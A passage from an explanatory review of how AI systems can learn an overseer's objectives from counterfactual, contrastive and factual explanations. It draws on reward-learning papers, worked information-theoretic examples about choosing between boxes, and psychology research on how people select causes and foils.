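The second step uses a backward counterfactual, which describes what would have had to be different for the robot to succeed. Because this can be vague, the step uses the smallest such change. In the third step, the overseer gives their own counterfactual verdict: "I would have wanted the mug just the same if it had been ceramic."

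Twenty people judged 12 failures each, in two simple navigation worlds and a simulated robot-arm task with 29 shapes and 81 colours. They identified the feature behind the failure significantly more often when they saw the counterfactual (p < 0.001 in each setting), and the improvement was largest in the robot-arm task. In a pilot study without counterfactuals, none of the five participants did better than chance. Peng and colleagues describe the main study as a comparison between groups, but they also report that people answered first without the counterfactual and then with it. If so, some of the improvement may come from judging the same failure twice.

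When a counterfactual did not fit their goal, such as a red object when the goal was to reach a blue one, participants correctly rejected it 79% of the time. This matters because a person could simply accept whatever the program suggests. However, the researchers assigned the goals, so participants knew what they wanted before they answered.

Training the robot on the more accurate answers also made it adapt more efficiently. But the method needs a list of features that might matter and a way to edit each one in an image. It also searches through the possible changes one by one, which may be impractical in a cluttered kitchen.

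A program can give similar help with text. In *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (2024), a program wrote counterfactual examples for people to label, and these were enough to start the model's learning when the real data contained no labelled examples. Judging an imagined case is much like making an ordinary comparison, so most of the extra effort disappears. However, people who only judge cases lose the chance to raise a feature missing from the program's examples.

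### What else changes in the imagined case

Suppose an overseer says of a box, "had it been blue, I would not have wanted it," because blue boxes usually come from an unreliable maker. The statement is true, but a learner that imagines the same box painted blue will conclude that the overseer dislikes blue. A truthful counterfactual can therefore lead the learner to rule out the overseer's real objective.

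Survey researchers have studied the same problem. To test whether the public is less willing to attack democracies, they may describe a country that is developing nuclear weapons, calling it "a democracy" in one version of the survey and "not a democracy" in the other. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, point out that the label also changes what people believe about the country's location, trade and culture, so those beliefs could explain any difference in their answers. Researchers showed some awareness of this problem in only 14% of the reviewed experiments that used imagined scenarios.

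Imagining a different size for the box should also change whatever follows from its size. If the box had been small, for example, the toys would not have fitted. Features that merely tend to accompany size or colour, such as the maker, should stay the same. Dafoe and colleagues used four survey experiments to compare three ways of keeping beliefs about such background features constant.

| Remedy | Equivalent for an overseer | Result |
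|---|---|---|
| Ask people to consider the scenario in the abstract | "Just think of a blue box" | Did not help |
| Specify the background details | "The same box from the same maker, but blue" | Helped for the specified details and ones closely tied to them |
| Describe a scenario in which chance decided the feature | "The maker picked colours by lottery, and this box came out blue" | Tended to help for all background details, but raised other issues |

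The second remedy is probably the most practical for a learner that can ask questions. If the overseer would accept a blue box from the same maker, the learner can conclude that the maker was the reason for the first answer. But the learner has to suspect the maker before it can ask. The lottery does not require that suspicion, because chance breaks the link between colour and everything that usually accompanies it.

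Language models that edit text also change more than they should. When asked to reverse the sentiment of an answer and nothing else, GPT-4o almost always corrects spelling mistakes too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a feature affects a reward model's score, and corrects for this side effect by rewriting the text twice. Suppose a reward model adds three points for a positive tone and subtracts one for spelling mistakes. A positive answer with mistakes then scores 2. The first rewrite makes it negative and corrects the spelling, so it scores 0, and the difference of two points understates the effect of tone. The second rewrite makes it positive again but leaves the spelling correct, so it scores 3. The difference between the two rewrites is three points, which is the correct effect of tone.

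Reber and colleagues prove that this works on average if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to that of the other features. The first condition would fail if making an answer politer lengthened it and making it ruder shortened it, since the two rewrites would still differ in length. RATE examines reward models, but the same technique could produce cleaner pairs for an overseer to judge.

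### One change at a time

Even when everyone agrees on the imagined case, a judgment about it reveals little about the objective. "Had the box been small, I would not have wanted it" doesn't specify how large the box has to be or whether its lid, price or weight matters. With ten features that can each be present or absent, there are 1,023 ways to change one or more of them, and a yes-or-no answer about one of these changes gives at most one bit of information.

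An overseer can cover many cases at once by saying "I would have chosen it whatever its colour". Peng and colleagues' robot relies on this kind of statement. When a person says that colour doesn't matter, the program can create a training example for each of the 81 colours. The overseer may not have considered all 81, though. Peng and colleagues note that someone may be happy with blue and green but not with red, and their method cannot record this.

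The other way to learn more from each answer is to choose the imagined cases carefully. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) describes a program that chooses them for the reverse purpose, to show people what a reward model has learned. The program displays part of an agent's behaviour next to an alternative, with the reward model's score for each. It looks for alternatives that are short, realistic and similar to the original, start at a moment when the agent's decision mattered, receive a clearly different score and don't repeat earlier examples.

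These criteria can conflict, since the smallest change is not always the most realistic, and Wehner and colleagues had to search for the best balance between them. Most of the criteria would also suit questions to an overseer. The exception is the requirement that the score be clearly different, because a program that is still learning the objective can't predict which changes would alter the verdict. It can only look for cases where the remaining candidate objectives imply different verdicts, as Bıyık and colleagues' method does for ordinary comparisons.

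## How much each form rules out when the explainer is truthful

Suppose the overseer knows exactly what they want and describes it truthfully. Then any difference in how much the learner finds out comes from the form of the explanation and how the learner interprets it.

### Explanations as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose one way of interpreting many kinds of feedback. They treat whatever the overseer does as a choice from a set of options, including options that nobody spelled out. Someone who switches a robot off, for example, could have left it running. Switching it off stands for the robot's path up to that moment followed by standing still. Leaving it on stands for the path it would have taken. The learner can score both paths, so it can treat the switch as a comparison between them. In general,

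P(option) = exp(k × score of what the option stands for) / sum of the same expression over all options

Here k is how reliably the overseer picks the best option. With two options and k = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

To use a sentence as feedback, the learner must know what the sentence stands for. Jeon and colleagues let an instruction such as "avoid the rug" stand for all the paths that stay off the rug. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats statements about features similarly. A description scores every situation with a certain feature, and a "descriptive preference" ranks situations with one feature above situations with another.

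A reason for a choice also depends on what the overseer was looking at. For contrastive explanations, the learner can use Basu and colleagues' formula for naming the feature most responsible for a preference. The same idea extends to the other two forms.

| Form | What the overseer picks from | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Properties of the chosen box | ∝ exp(k × weight of the property × amount of it in the chosen box) |
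| Contrastive | Differences between the boxes | ∝ exp(k × weight of the property × difference between the boxes) |
| Counterfactual | "I would still have chosen it" or "I would not" | Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the changed box and the other one |

The factual and contrastive formulas differ only in whether the learner takes the foil into account. If the two boxes are equally sturdy, an overseer who cares about sturdiness is likely to mention it in a factual explanation, but in a contrastive one they are no more likely to mention it than a property they don't care about.

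This example applies the contrastive formula with k = 2.5, a value that Basu and colleagues used in their simulations. Two overseers have each chosen a large red box over a small blue one. One gives a point for size and nothing for colour, and the other gives a point for redness and nothing for size, so the choice alone does not distinguish their objectives. The first has a 92% chance of naming size as the reason, and the second has an 8% chance. Hearing "Because it is larger" therefore multiplies the odds of the size objective over the colour objective by about twelve.

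As k grows, the likelihoods approach certainty, and each piece of feedback simply rules out some candidate objectives. Counting how many objectives each form rules out then gives a way to compare the forms.

### Eighty-one candidate objectives

Box A is large, red, lidded and sturdy. Box B is small, blue, open and sturdy. The overseer gives each of four features (large, red, lidded and sturdy) a weight of −1, 0 or +1, and a box's score is the sum of the weights of the features it has. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 candidate objectives, which the learner considers equally likely at first. The overseer makes no mistakes and has no preference between boxes with equal scores.

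Both boxes are sturdy, so A's lead over B is the sum of the weights for size, colour and lid. Those three weights have 27 possible combinations, of which ten put A ahead, ten put B ahead and seven produce a tie. The weight for sturdiness can take any of its three values in each case, so preferring A leaves 10 × 3 = 30 candidates.

The ambiguity among equally likely candidates is the base-2 logarithm of their number. The preference reduces this by 1.43 bits, from 6.34 to 4.91. The reduction is more than one bit because the overseer had three possible answers, including "no preference".

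### What more of the same data cannot settle

Asking the same question again would not help, because all 30 candidates predict the same answer. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses this problem in general. It groups together all the objectives that would produce the same data. The learner can't tell the true objective from others in the same group, however much of that data it collects, so the objective is only partially identifiable. One source of data is less ambiguous than another if it splits the other source's groups into smaller ones.

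An overseer who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, how often the overseer picks A reveals the size of A's lead. Unlimited repetitions would separate the 30 candidates into groups of 18, 9 and 3, for leads of one, two and three points. Skalse and colleagues point out that this depends heavily on the exact pattern of mistakes. Each pair must also come up many times, and even then the comparisons would reveal nothing about sturdiness.

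Other comparisons could also resolve the ambiguity in this example, without any explanation. Four pairs of boxes, each pair differing in a single feature, would reveal the four weights one by one and so identify the objective among all 81. Explanations matter when nobody can produce suitable pairs, or when a sentence takes less effort than another comparison.

Some ambiguity is also harmless. If every box the learner will handle is sturdy, it doesn't need to know how much weight the objective gives to sturdiness. Skalse and colleagues therefore judge a source of data by whether the objectives it leaves open would lead to different behaviour. But the same ambiguity may cause trouble in a warehouse that stocks flimsy boxes.

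### What each sentence rules out

The table shows how many of the 30 candidates remain after each truthful explanation. The counterfactual statements accumulate from one row to the next, while every other row starts from all 30. A literal reading rules out only the objectives under which the sentence would be false. "Still prefer" and "not prefer" compare the changed box A with the original box B.

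| What the overseer says | Candidates left | Bits removed since the choice |
|---|---|---|
| "It is sturdy" | 10 | 1.58 |
| "It is large" | 18 | 0.74 |
| "It is larger than B", read literally | 18 | 0.74 |
| "It is larger than B", read exhaustively | 3 | 3.32 |
| "Had A been small, I would not have preferred it" | 9 | 1.74 |
| Adding "had it been blue, or had it been open, I still would" | 3 | 3.32 |
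| Adding "had A alone been flimsy, I would not" | 1 | 4.91 |

"It is sturdy" removes more ambiguity than "it is large" because the choice gave no evidence about sturdiness. Of the 30 candidates, 10 give sturdiness a weight of +1, while 18 give size a weight of +1. The choice had therefore already made it likely that the overseer wants a large box, so confirming this adds less information.

Read literally, "it is larger than B" rules out no more objectives than "it is large", because both mean that size has a weight of +1. Naming the foil, B, makes a difference only when the learner also draws conclusions from what the overseer didn't mention. On the exhaustive reading, the overseer has mentioned every difference that matters, so colour and lids have no weight and only the weight of sturdiness remains uncertain.

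The counterfactual about size rules out more than either of these sentences because it concerns the whole decision. Without its size advantage, A's lead would be the sum of the weights for colour and lid. The overseer says that this would not have been enough, so the sum must be zero or less. Since A was actually ahead, size must have a weight of +1 and the other two weights must sum to zero. Either both are zero or one is +1 and the other −1, which gives three combinations. Sturdiness can still have any of its three weights, so nine possibilities remain.

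The statements about a blue box and an open box then rule out a weight of −1 for redness and for lids, so both weights must be zero. This leaves the same three candidates as the exhaustive reading of "it is larger than B". The overseer had to give three verdicts instead of one sentence, but the learner didn't have to assume anything about what the overseer left out. A fourth verdict, about a flimsy version of A, settles the weight of sturdiness.

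Combining forms can also rule out many candidates. "It is larger than B" and "it is sturdy" together leave six candidates when read literally, but only one if the learner reads the contrastive sentence exhaustively and the other literally. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that combining two sources of data reduces ambiguity if neither is at least as informative as the other in every respect. They add that most of the usual sources, such as demonstrations and comparisons, seem to leave similar things open when the environment stays the same.

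If overseers gave complete explanations, the choice of form would matter much less. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves this for explanations of a single decision by a program, using two lists. One contains every minimal set of properties that guarantees the decision, much like factual explanations. The other contains every minimal set of properties that, if changed, could reverse it. The paper calls the sets in the second list contrastive explanations, but they are counterfactual in the sense used here.

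The complete list of features that guarantee a preference determines the complete list of minimal changes that reverse it, and vice versa. Suppose the overseer gives one point for a large box, one for a red box and none for anything else. "Large" guarantees the preference for A, and so does "red", so the only minimal change that reverses it is to make A both small and blue. Someone who knew that this was the only such change could work out the two guarantees. People who explain a choice rarely give the full list, so in practice the forms differ in which part they lead people to mention.

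Even a complete list for one decision may not identify the objective. An overseer who only wants a large box and one who also dislikes sturdy boxes would give the same two lists for A, because for both, size alone guarantees the preference and changing size alone reverses it.

### What the overseer leaves unsaid

The exhaustive reading removes 3.32 bits in the table, but it can also rule out the true objective. Suppose the overseer gives one point for size, one for redness and none for a lid. They truthfully say "it is larger than B" and don't mention colour. The exhaustive reading leaves three candidates, all of which treat colour as irrelevant. If the overseer later prefers a large red box to an otherwise identical blue one, that choice contradicts all three.

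Reading a factual explanation as exhaustive is riskier still, because the reading covers every property of the box. "It is large" would leave one candidate objective, in which the overseer doesn't care whether the box is sturdy. "It is sturdy" would leave none, because an overseer who cared only about sturdiness would have had no reason to prefer A to B. But an overseer who wants both size and sturdiness can say only "it is larger than B" without being misunderstood, because the boxes don't differ in sturdiness.

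How much the learner should infer from an omission depends on how the overseer chooses what to say. The table shows the chance that size is the only difference that matters, given that the overseer said only "it is larger than B".

| The learner's assumption | Chance that only size counts |
|---|---|
| The sentence is true, and the omissions mean nothing | 17% |
| The overseer names, at random, one of the differences that favoured A | 30% |
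| The overseer names every difference that favoured A | 100% |

If overseers name one favourable difference at random, the exhaustive reading rules out the true objective 70% of the time in this example. If they name every favourable difference, it does so 30% of the time. An overseer who says "it is larger and it is red" may be indifferent to lids, or may dislike them and have chosen A despite its lid. The 100% in the table depends on all the weights having the same magnitude. An overseer who gives five points for size and minus two for redness would also name only size. ReCouPLe's loose constraint, unlike its strict one, allows for such unmentioned influences.

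*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) presents a general model of how people learn from explanations. In its example, Bob asks Alice why she is tanned, and she says that she has just been in Rome. Bob knows that a tan needs either a trip to Rome and sunshine there or a visit to a tanning salon. Five combinations of these facts would explain the tan, and Alice's answer leaves only two of them. It was sunny in Rome in both, so Bob learns about the weather even though Alice didn't mention it.

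This much follows from what "because" means. In the next step of the model, the speaker picks a sentence by weighing how much it will help the listener make good decisions against the effort of saying and understanding it. A more sophisticated listener then infers which situations would have led such a speaker to pick that sentence. If a neighbour's house has burned down and Bob is deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof, the helpful answer tells him whether thatch was a cause. A recent drought may have contributed too, but mentioning it would help him less because he can't change the weather.

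The model suggests that an omission rules out less than the exhaustive reading implies. An overseer may leave out colour because it doesn't matter, because it won't affect the decisions ahead, or because it isn't worth another clause. Harding and colleagues assume in their examples that the speaker is fully cooperative and knows all the facts. They measure an explanation by how much it improves the listener's decisions. This measure can be negative, which means that saying nothing would have been better.

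Jeon and colleagues add that the kind of feedback people choose is informative in itself. Someone who switches a robot off could have corrected its movement instead, so they probably thought a correction would not be enough. Similarly, an overseer who volunteers "it is sturdy" when both boxes are sturdy is probably thinking of boxes that aren't.

All these inferences depend on a model of how people talk, and *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* argues that no model of human psychology will be exactly right. A learner that assigns probabilities to objectives, as in the reward-rational framework, can recover from a wrong interpretation when later evidence contradicts it, but not if it has completely ruled out the true objective.

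Counterfactuals can have this problem too, since a learner may treat a feature as irrelevant because the overseer never thought to change it. Joshi and He tested this on yes-or-no questions about short texts, as well as the sentence pairs described earlier. On the questions, models trained on examples in which people had only added or removed negations were 72.9% accurate on other negations, compared with 62.6% for models trained on ordinary data. But they were slightly less accurate than the ordinary models on examples in which people had replaced single words, at 63.2% compared with 65.8%. Training on the word replacements improved accuracy on every kind of edit tested.

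### Judging a question before its answer

"Had A been small, I would not have preferred it" removed 1.74 bits because the answer happened to be the less likely one. If the overseer had said "I would still have preferred it", 21 of the 30 candidates would have remained, and the learner would have gained only 0.51 bits. Before asking, the learner should expect the first answer with a probability of 9/30 and the second with a probability of 21/30. The expected yield is therefore

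(9/30) × 1.74 + (21/30) × 0.51 = 0.88 bits

The same calculation works for any counterfactual question.

| Question asked after the choice | Left if "I would still prefer A" | Left if "I would not" | Expected bits | Bits from the less informative answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What if A had been small? | 21 | 9 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| What if A had been flimsy? | 24 | 6 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| What if the boxes had swapped colours? | 15 | 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

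The question about swapping the colours is the best of these because it splits the candidates evenly. It is also best by the cautious standard in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), which ranks feedback by how much its least informative answer would help. A question's value changes as the learner finds out more. Once the answers about size, colour and lid have left only three candidates, asking about a flimsy A is worth 0.92 bits instead of 0.72.

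The earlier table therefore overstates how much counterfactual explanations typically rule out. Its four verdicts removed 4.91 bits, but asking the same four questions of a randomly chosen overseer who prefers A would remove 3.07 bits on average. For example, an overseer who cares about both size and redness would say they still preferred A after each change, because the remaining feature would be enough.

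An open question such as "what made A better than B?" has more possible answers than a yes-or-no question, so it can yield more than one bit. If the overseer names one favourable difference at random, and the learner allows for this, the answer yields 0.83 bits on average, slightly less than the counterfactual about size. If the overseer names every favourable difference, the average is 2.72 bits. One contrastive explanation therefore gives as much information as about one to three counterfactual verdicts, depending largely on how completely people answer.

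These figures are upper limits for a real overseer. With weights of one point and the Bradley-Terry formula, an overseer would pick the better box only 73% of the time when it leads by one point. A single verdict would then shift the probabilities without ruling anything out.

Jeon and colleagues use expected yield to choose between kinds of feedback, and suggest subtracting a penalty for the person's time. In their tests, demonstrations were best early on, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) shows with a worked example that the ranking of demonstrations and comparisons can depend on the environment's parameters, even when it doesn't change over time.

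Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that the ranking can also depend on the amount of data. They compared four kinds of feedback and measured ambiguity as the volume of all the sets of weights that fitted the data. When each kind had a budget of five queries, demonstrations left the least ambiguity and emergency stops the most. With unlimited data, comparisons left the least, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. A single demonstration shows that the chosen path is at least as good as many alternatives, whereas each comparison adds only one constraint. With enough data, however, comparisons can cover pairs of bad behaviours that no competent demonstrator would show.

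None of these studies included explanations, but a similar reversal seems possible. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that a statement about a feature may change a reward model more than advice on a single action, because it applies to more cases. A few such statements might therefore remove a lot of ambiguity, but counterfactual verdicts might be needed to determine how features trade off.

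### Studies that compare the forms

No published study appears to have compared any two of the three forms (factual, contrastive and counterfactual) when the same people, or people with the same budget of time or questions, used them to explain their choices to an AI system. Karalus tested factual marks in one paper and, with Lindner, counterfactuals in another, but the tasks were different. Lampinen and colleagues compared explanations given before an agent's choice with explanations given after it, but only the later ones contained a verdict.

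Basu and colleagues' driving study comes closest to holding the people constant, since each participant answered as many questions with a contrastive reason as without. However, it compares only one form of explanation with none, and the questions with a reason took more effort because each required two answers. In their simulations, the benefit depended on the quality of the reasons. When simulated overseers named features at random, the learner did about as well as it did from comparisons alone. Letting them say "I don't know" instead of guessing raised the probability that the learner gave to objectives close to the true one from 0.6 to 0.8.

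Two lines of research on text classification allow an indirect comparison of factual marks with counterfactual edits. In *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021) trained models on 1,200 film reviews in which people had marked the passages that revealed the verdict. One model learned to predict the marks along with the verdict, while another learned to pick out the relevant words and classified the review using only those. The table sets this study's BERT results beside those from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's edited film reviews. It shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the same model trained without the additional feedback.

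| Feedback | Amazon reviews | Twitter posts | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks, predicted along with the verdict | +5.4 | +2.6 | −1.1 |
| Marks, used to select the words the model sees | +14.2 | −2.0 | +4.8 |
| Counterfactual edits | +5.1 | +3.6 | +4.1 |

The edits helped more consistently, but marks produced the largest gain. The result also depended heavily on how the model used the marks, with the two methods differing by almost nine points on Amazon reviews. The comparison between edits and marks is rough because the training reviews and the people were different. The edits also doubled the number of texts, although the baseline had as many. Accuracy without marks varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points on Twitter posts. Marks may also take less work than edits. With another language model, ELECTRA, marking a quarter of the reviews raised accuracy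 on Yelp from 79.0% to 84.5%, almost the same as marking all of them.

Kaushik and colleagues asked whether marks could replace the more expensive edits. According to Katakkar and colleagues, that study replaced the passages identified by each method with random words and found the same pattern for both. So both methods found passages that mattered, but this doesn't show which one removes more ambiguity.

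Marks brought no clear benefit when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and Huang and colleagues had found the same for edits. Katakkar and colleagues offer a possible reason. People had marked about 21% of the vocabulary at least once in the film reviews, but about 80% in the sentence pairs, where almost any word can matter and the same word can support opposite verdicts in different pairs. Marks may therefore do little to narrow down which words matter in this task.

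In *Functional Rule Inference from Causal Selection Explanations*, Navarre, Konuk and colleagues (2024) compared types of explanation on one task. They asked people to work out the hidden rule behind the outcomes of random draws from urns. Some participants also learned which event people would pick out as the cause of each outcome. Their guesses were significantly closer to the true rule than those of participants who saw only the outcomes, or who received other explanations of which events were causally relevant. This supports the idea that listeners learn from the speaker's choice of cause, as well as from the fact that it is a cause. However, the experiment tested inference about urn draws, not about anyone's preferences. In a later thesis, *Causal Explanations and Continuous Computation*, Konuk proposes that explanations work as instructions about where to direct attention.

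Researchers have more directly compared explanations that machines give to people. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) found that, for software agents built around beliefs, desires and intentions, contrastive explanations were significantly shorter than full ones. It also describes a study of autonomous vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues. People who received contrastive explanations did not understand the vehicle significantly better than those who received plain "why" explanations, but they were better at judging who was accountable for a collision or near miss. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), 17 people rated the clarity and usefulness of causal and counterfactual explanations of events in a smart home. Such ratings show which explanations people like to receive, but not how many candidate objectives a learner could rule out if the same people did the explaining.

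## Which forms people give when asked why

The calculations for the box example assumed that the overseer says whatever the learner needs to hear. In practice, people usually explain something by citing one or two causes, without mentioning a foil. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things. Most authors in this field agree with the contrastivists that an explanation has a foil even if nobody names it. "Because it is large" can therefore be a contrastive explanation even though it is worded as a factual one.

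In an experiment included in Miller's survey, Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked some people to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a particular category. Those describing mentioned more features overall, while those explaining focused on features that distinguish one category from another. An overseer explaining a choice between two boxes is therefore likely to leave out a lid that both have, but would be more likely to mention it when describing the chosen box.

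### Guessing the foil

An unstated foil does no harm if the listener guesses it correctly. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how people guess the foil. In one story, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. The person may be wondering why Sally did it rather than Frank, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. About 200 people, divided into four groups, read 15 such stories with three options each. One group chose the foil they thought the questioner had in mind. The other three groups chose, respectively, the event most likely to happen next, the one closest to what happened, and the one that could have happened instead.

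Judgments of what could have happened instead accounted for 67% of the variation in the chosen foils, compared with 37% for closeness and 33% for predictions of what would happen next. So people seem to use what they now know about the outcome to work out what would have surprised the questioner. But they chose from a short list and might have thought of other foils on their own.

Besch and Gerstenberg also gave the task to four language models, which had to answer with a single letter. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice matched the most popular human choice in 12 of the 15 stories, and GPT-5.2's matched it in 10. Two smaller models matched it in six and five, about what random guessing would produce. Newer models may do better, especially if they can reason first, but Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may need to state the foil when they talk to chatbots.

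When an overseer compares two answers, the rejected one is an obvious foil. The foil is less clear when an overseer rates a single answer and writes "because it is polite", since the learner has to guess what sort of answer the overseer expected. Letting overseers pick their own foil could introduce bias. In research by Amemiya, people who wanted others to support or reject a public health policy systematically showed them comparison cases that favoured their own position.

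### One cause out of many

Even when the foil is clear, people usually have several causes to choose from. Miller mentions a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car crash, in which more than 20 events and 30 causes contribute to the accident, yet people who explain the crash cite only a few.

Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, propose that people explain events by citing abnormal conditions. For example, people explain the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger by its faulty seals, not the oxygen in the atmosphere. The faulty seals pass a contrastive test because they distinguish this launch from others, and a counterfactual test because the shuttle would not have exploded without the fault.

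In *A conversational model of causal explanation*, Hilton (1991) adds that explanations follow the ordinary rules of conversation. Speakers try to say things that are probably true, informative, relevant and clear. It would be true but uninformative to mention the oxygen, because the listener already knows about it. Similarly, an overseer may not mention the lid because people know that a toy box needs one, but an AI system may not know this.

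People also prefer to explain a thing by its own visible properties. In an example from Cimpian and Salomon, whose work Miller reviews, people who find spiders scary are more likely to mention the spiders' legs than their parents' fear of spiders, even though such fears run in families. So an overseer who avoids blue boxes because their maker is unreliable might say only that the boxes are blue.

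### What listeners infer from the choice of cause

Listeners can learn from what a speaker leaves out if they know how speakers choose their words. *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication* (Teneggi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game. Bob is thinking of one of three friends. One wears glasses and a hat, one wears only glasses, and one wears neither. If Bob says "my friend with glasses", Alice can infer that he means the one without a hat, because otherwise he would probably have mentioned the hat.

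A standard model of this reasoning has three steps, shown here for a Bob who can say only "glasses" or "hat":

1. A literal listener who hears "glasses" gives each of the two friends with glasses a 50% chance. One who hears "hat" is certain.
2. Bob chooses each word in proportion to how likely it is to lead the literal listener to the right friend. For the friend with both, he says "hat" two-thirds of the time and "glasses" one-third. For the friend with only glasses, he always says "glasses".
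3. Alice hears "glasses" and compares these probabilities. The chance that Bob means the friend without a hat is 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75%.

Bob's silence about the hat thus raises the probability from 50% to 75%. The exhaustive reading would raise it to 100%.

In this model, Bob mentions whatever best identifies his friend. People who explain events have other habits, which listeners use to infer things they weren't told. Suppose Suzy must pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school, and she is good at only one of them. If she says "I got in because I passed anatomy", most people would guess that anatomy was her weak subject. *Inference From Explanation*, by Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, opens with this example and reports two experiments that tested such inferences.

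Some participants watched two balls move toward a third. Each first had to pass a barrier, one of which let balls through 80% of the time and the other 20%. Both balls got through, and the third ball rolled through a gate. Other participants watched two employees enter an office and set off a motion detector, although their boss had told one of them to stay away. In some versions the outcome required both events, and in others either was enough. Participants chose which of the two events better explained the outcome.

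Participants then learned which event another person, Ben, had cited in a similar scene. They knew whether the outcome required both events, but had to judge whether Ben had cited the unusual one, meaning the unlikely ball or the forbidden employee. The table gives the results for the 154 participants who passed the checks.

| Scene | Cited the unusual event themselves | Inferred that Ben had cited the unusual event |
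|---|---|---|
| Balls, both needed | 93% | 90% |
| Balls, either enough | 27% | 43% |
| Employees, both needed | 87% | 91% |
| Employees, either enough | 37% | 41% |

People prefer to cite the unusual event only when the outcome required both events. When either would have been enough, most cite the ordinary one. Their inferences about Ben follow the same pattern.

The second experiment, with 143 participants, reversed the problem. Participants knew which event was unusual and had to infer whether the outcome had required both. On a scale from 0 (either was enough) to 100 (both were needed), their average answer was 74 if Ben had cited the unusual event and 27 if he had cited the ordinary one. This is close to what probability theory recommends. When the participants gave their own explanations, 87% cited the unusual event if both were needed and 33% did so if either was enough. If the two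 possibilities are equally likely beforehand, then

P(both needed, given that Ben cited the unusual event) = 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33) = 73%

This result is evidence against the exhaustive reading. Suppose nearly all boxes have lids but few are large, and an overseer accepts a large box with a lid "because it is large". The exhaustive reading implies that lids don't matter. But if both features counted in favour of the box, Kirfel and colleagues' results suggest that the overseer probably required both and mentioned only the rarer one.

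The experiments excluded the possibility that lids are irrelevant, but a learner should consider it. Suppose the learner begins with three equally likely possibilities: the overseer needs both features, would accept either, or cares only about size. Suppose also that an overseer who cares only about size always cites it, and that the other two kinds of overseer behave like Kirfel and colleagues' participants. After hearing "because it is large", the learner should assign the three possibilities probabilities of 40%, 15% and 45%, respectively. The exhaustive reading, that only size matters, would then be wrong 55% of the time.

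These percentages come from scenes with balls and motion detectors, so they are only a rough guide to how people explain preferences. In the second experiment, 80 participants switched between the unusual and the ordinary event as described, but 44 always cited the unusual event and 16 always cited the ordinary one. A learner that receives many explanations from one overseer could infer that person's habit.

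Harding and colleagues model speakers as choosing sentences that help listeners make decisions, and show that this model can account for some effects of norms on causal judgments. But speakers don't always know all the facts. In *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025), 284 people had to work out part of what had happened as well as choose a cause. The usual selection patterns appeared, but people's preferences departed from predictions in important ways.

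### Which alternatives people imagine

A counterfactual explanation requires the overseer to choose something to change, and people have strong habits in making these choices too. Miller describes a study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which a teenager on drugs drives a truck into Mr Jones's car and kills him. In one version of the story, Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home. In the other, he had taken his normal route but left early. Participants imagined being a member of his family and completed a sentence beginning "if only". They changed the route more often in the first version and the departure time more often in the second. When other participants took the viewpoint of the teenager's family, they more often changed something the teenager had done.

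People also tend to change deliberate actions when they imagine how events could have gone differently. In a story used by Girotto and colleagues, Mr Bianchi comes home late and finds his wife unconscious, and she later dies. He had stopped at a bar, and three events outside his control, such as heavy traffic, had also delayed him. Participants overwhelmingly imagined that he had not gone to the bar, wherever the stop came in the sequence.

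McCloy and the psychologist Ruth Byrne then used a similar story in which the man made several decisions that delayed him, including visiting his parents and stopping for a burger. Participants were more likely to name a decision as a cause if they considered it inappropriate, such as stopping for the burger. A minute spent with his parents delayed him as much as a minute spent on a burger, so these answers partly reflect what participants thought he should have done.

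When people think "if only", they can also imagine changing something that they wouldn't cite as the main cause of the outcome, even though the change would have prevented it. Mr Jones, who was killed by a drugged driver, would have lived if he had taken his usual route, but it would be odd to blame his death on the route rather than the driver.

This weakens one argument for counterfactual explanations. An overseer can use them to mention a lid that both boxes have, but may not think to. A lid is neither unusual nor something the overseer has just decided on, so someone completing the sentence "I would not have chosen this box if..." is unlikely to mention it. The learner may have to ask about the lid. However, these studies used stories about accidents, and people may imagine different changes when they think about their own preferences.

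### Goals and beliefs

People explain intentional actions differently from accidents. According to Bertram Malle, whose work Miller reviews at length, they use three kinds of explanation for intentional actions:

- Reasons are the goals, beliefs and values that led the person to act, as in "I wanted a box that would hold the toys."
- Causal histories explain where the reasons came from, such as the person's culture, personality or unconscious motives, as in "I grew up in a tidy house."
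- Enabling factors explain how the person was able to carry out the action, as in "I was strong enough to lift it."

For unintentional behaviour, people give causes, as in "my hand slipped". A learner would need to distinguish reasons from other answers, because overseers directly state what they want only when they give a reason.

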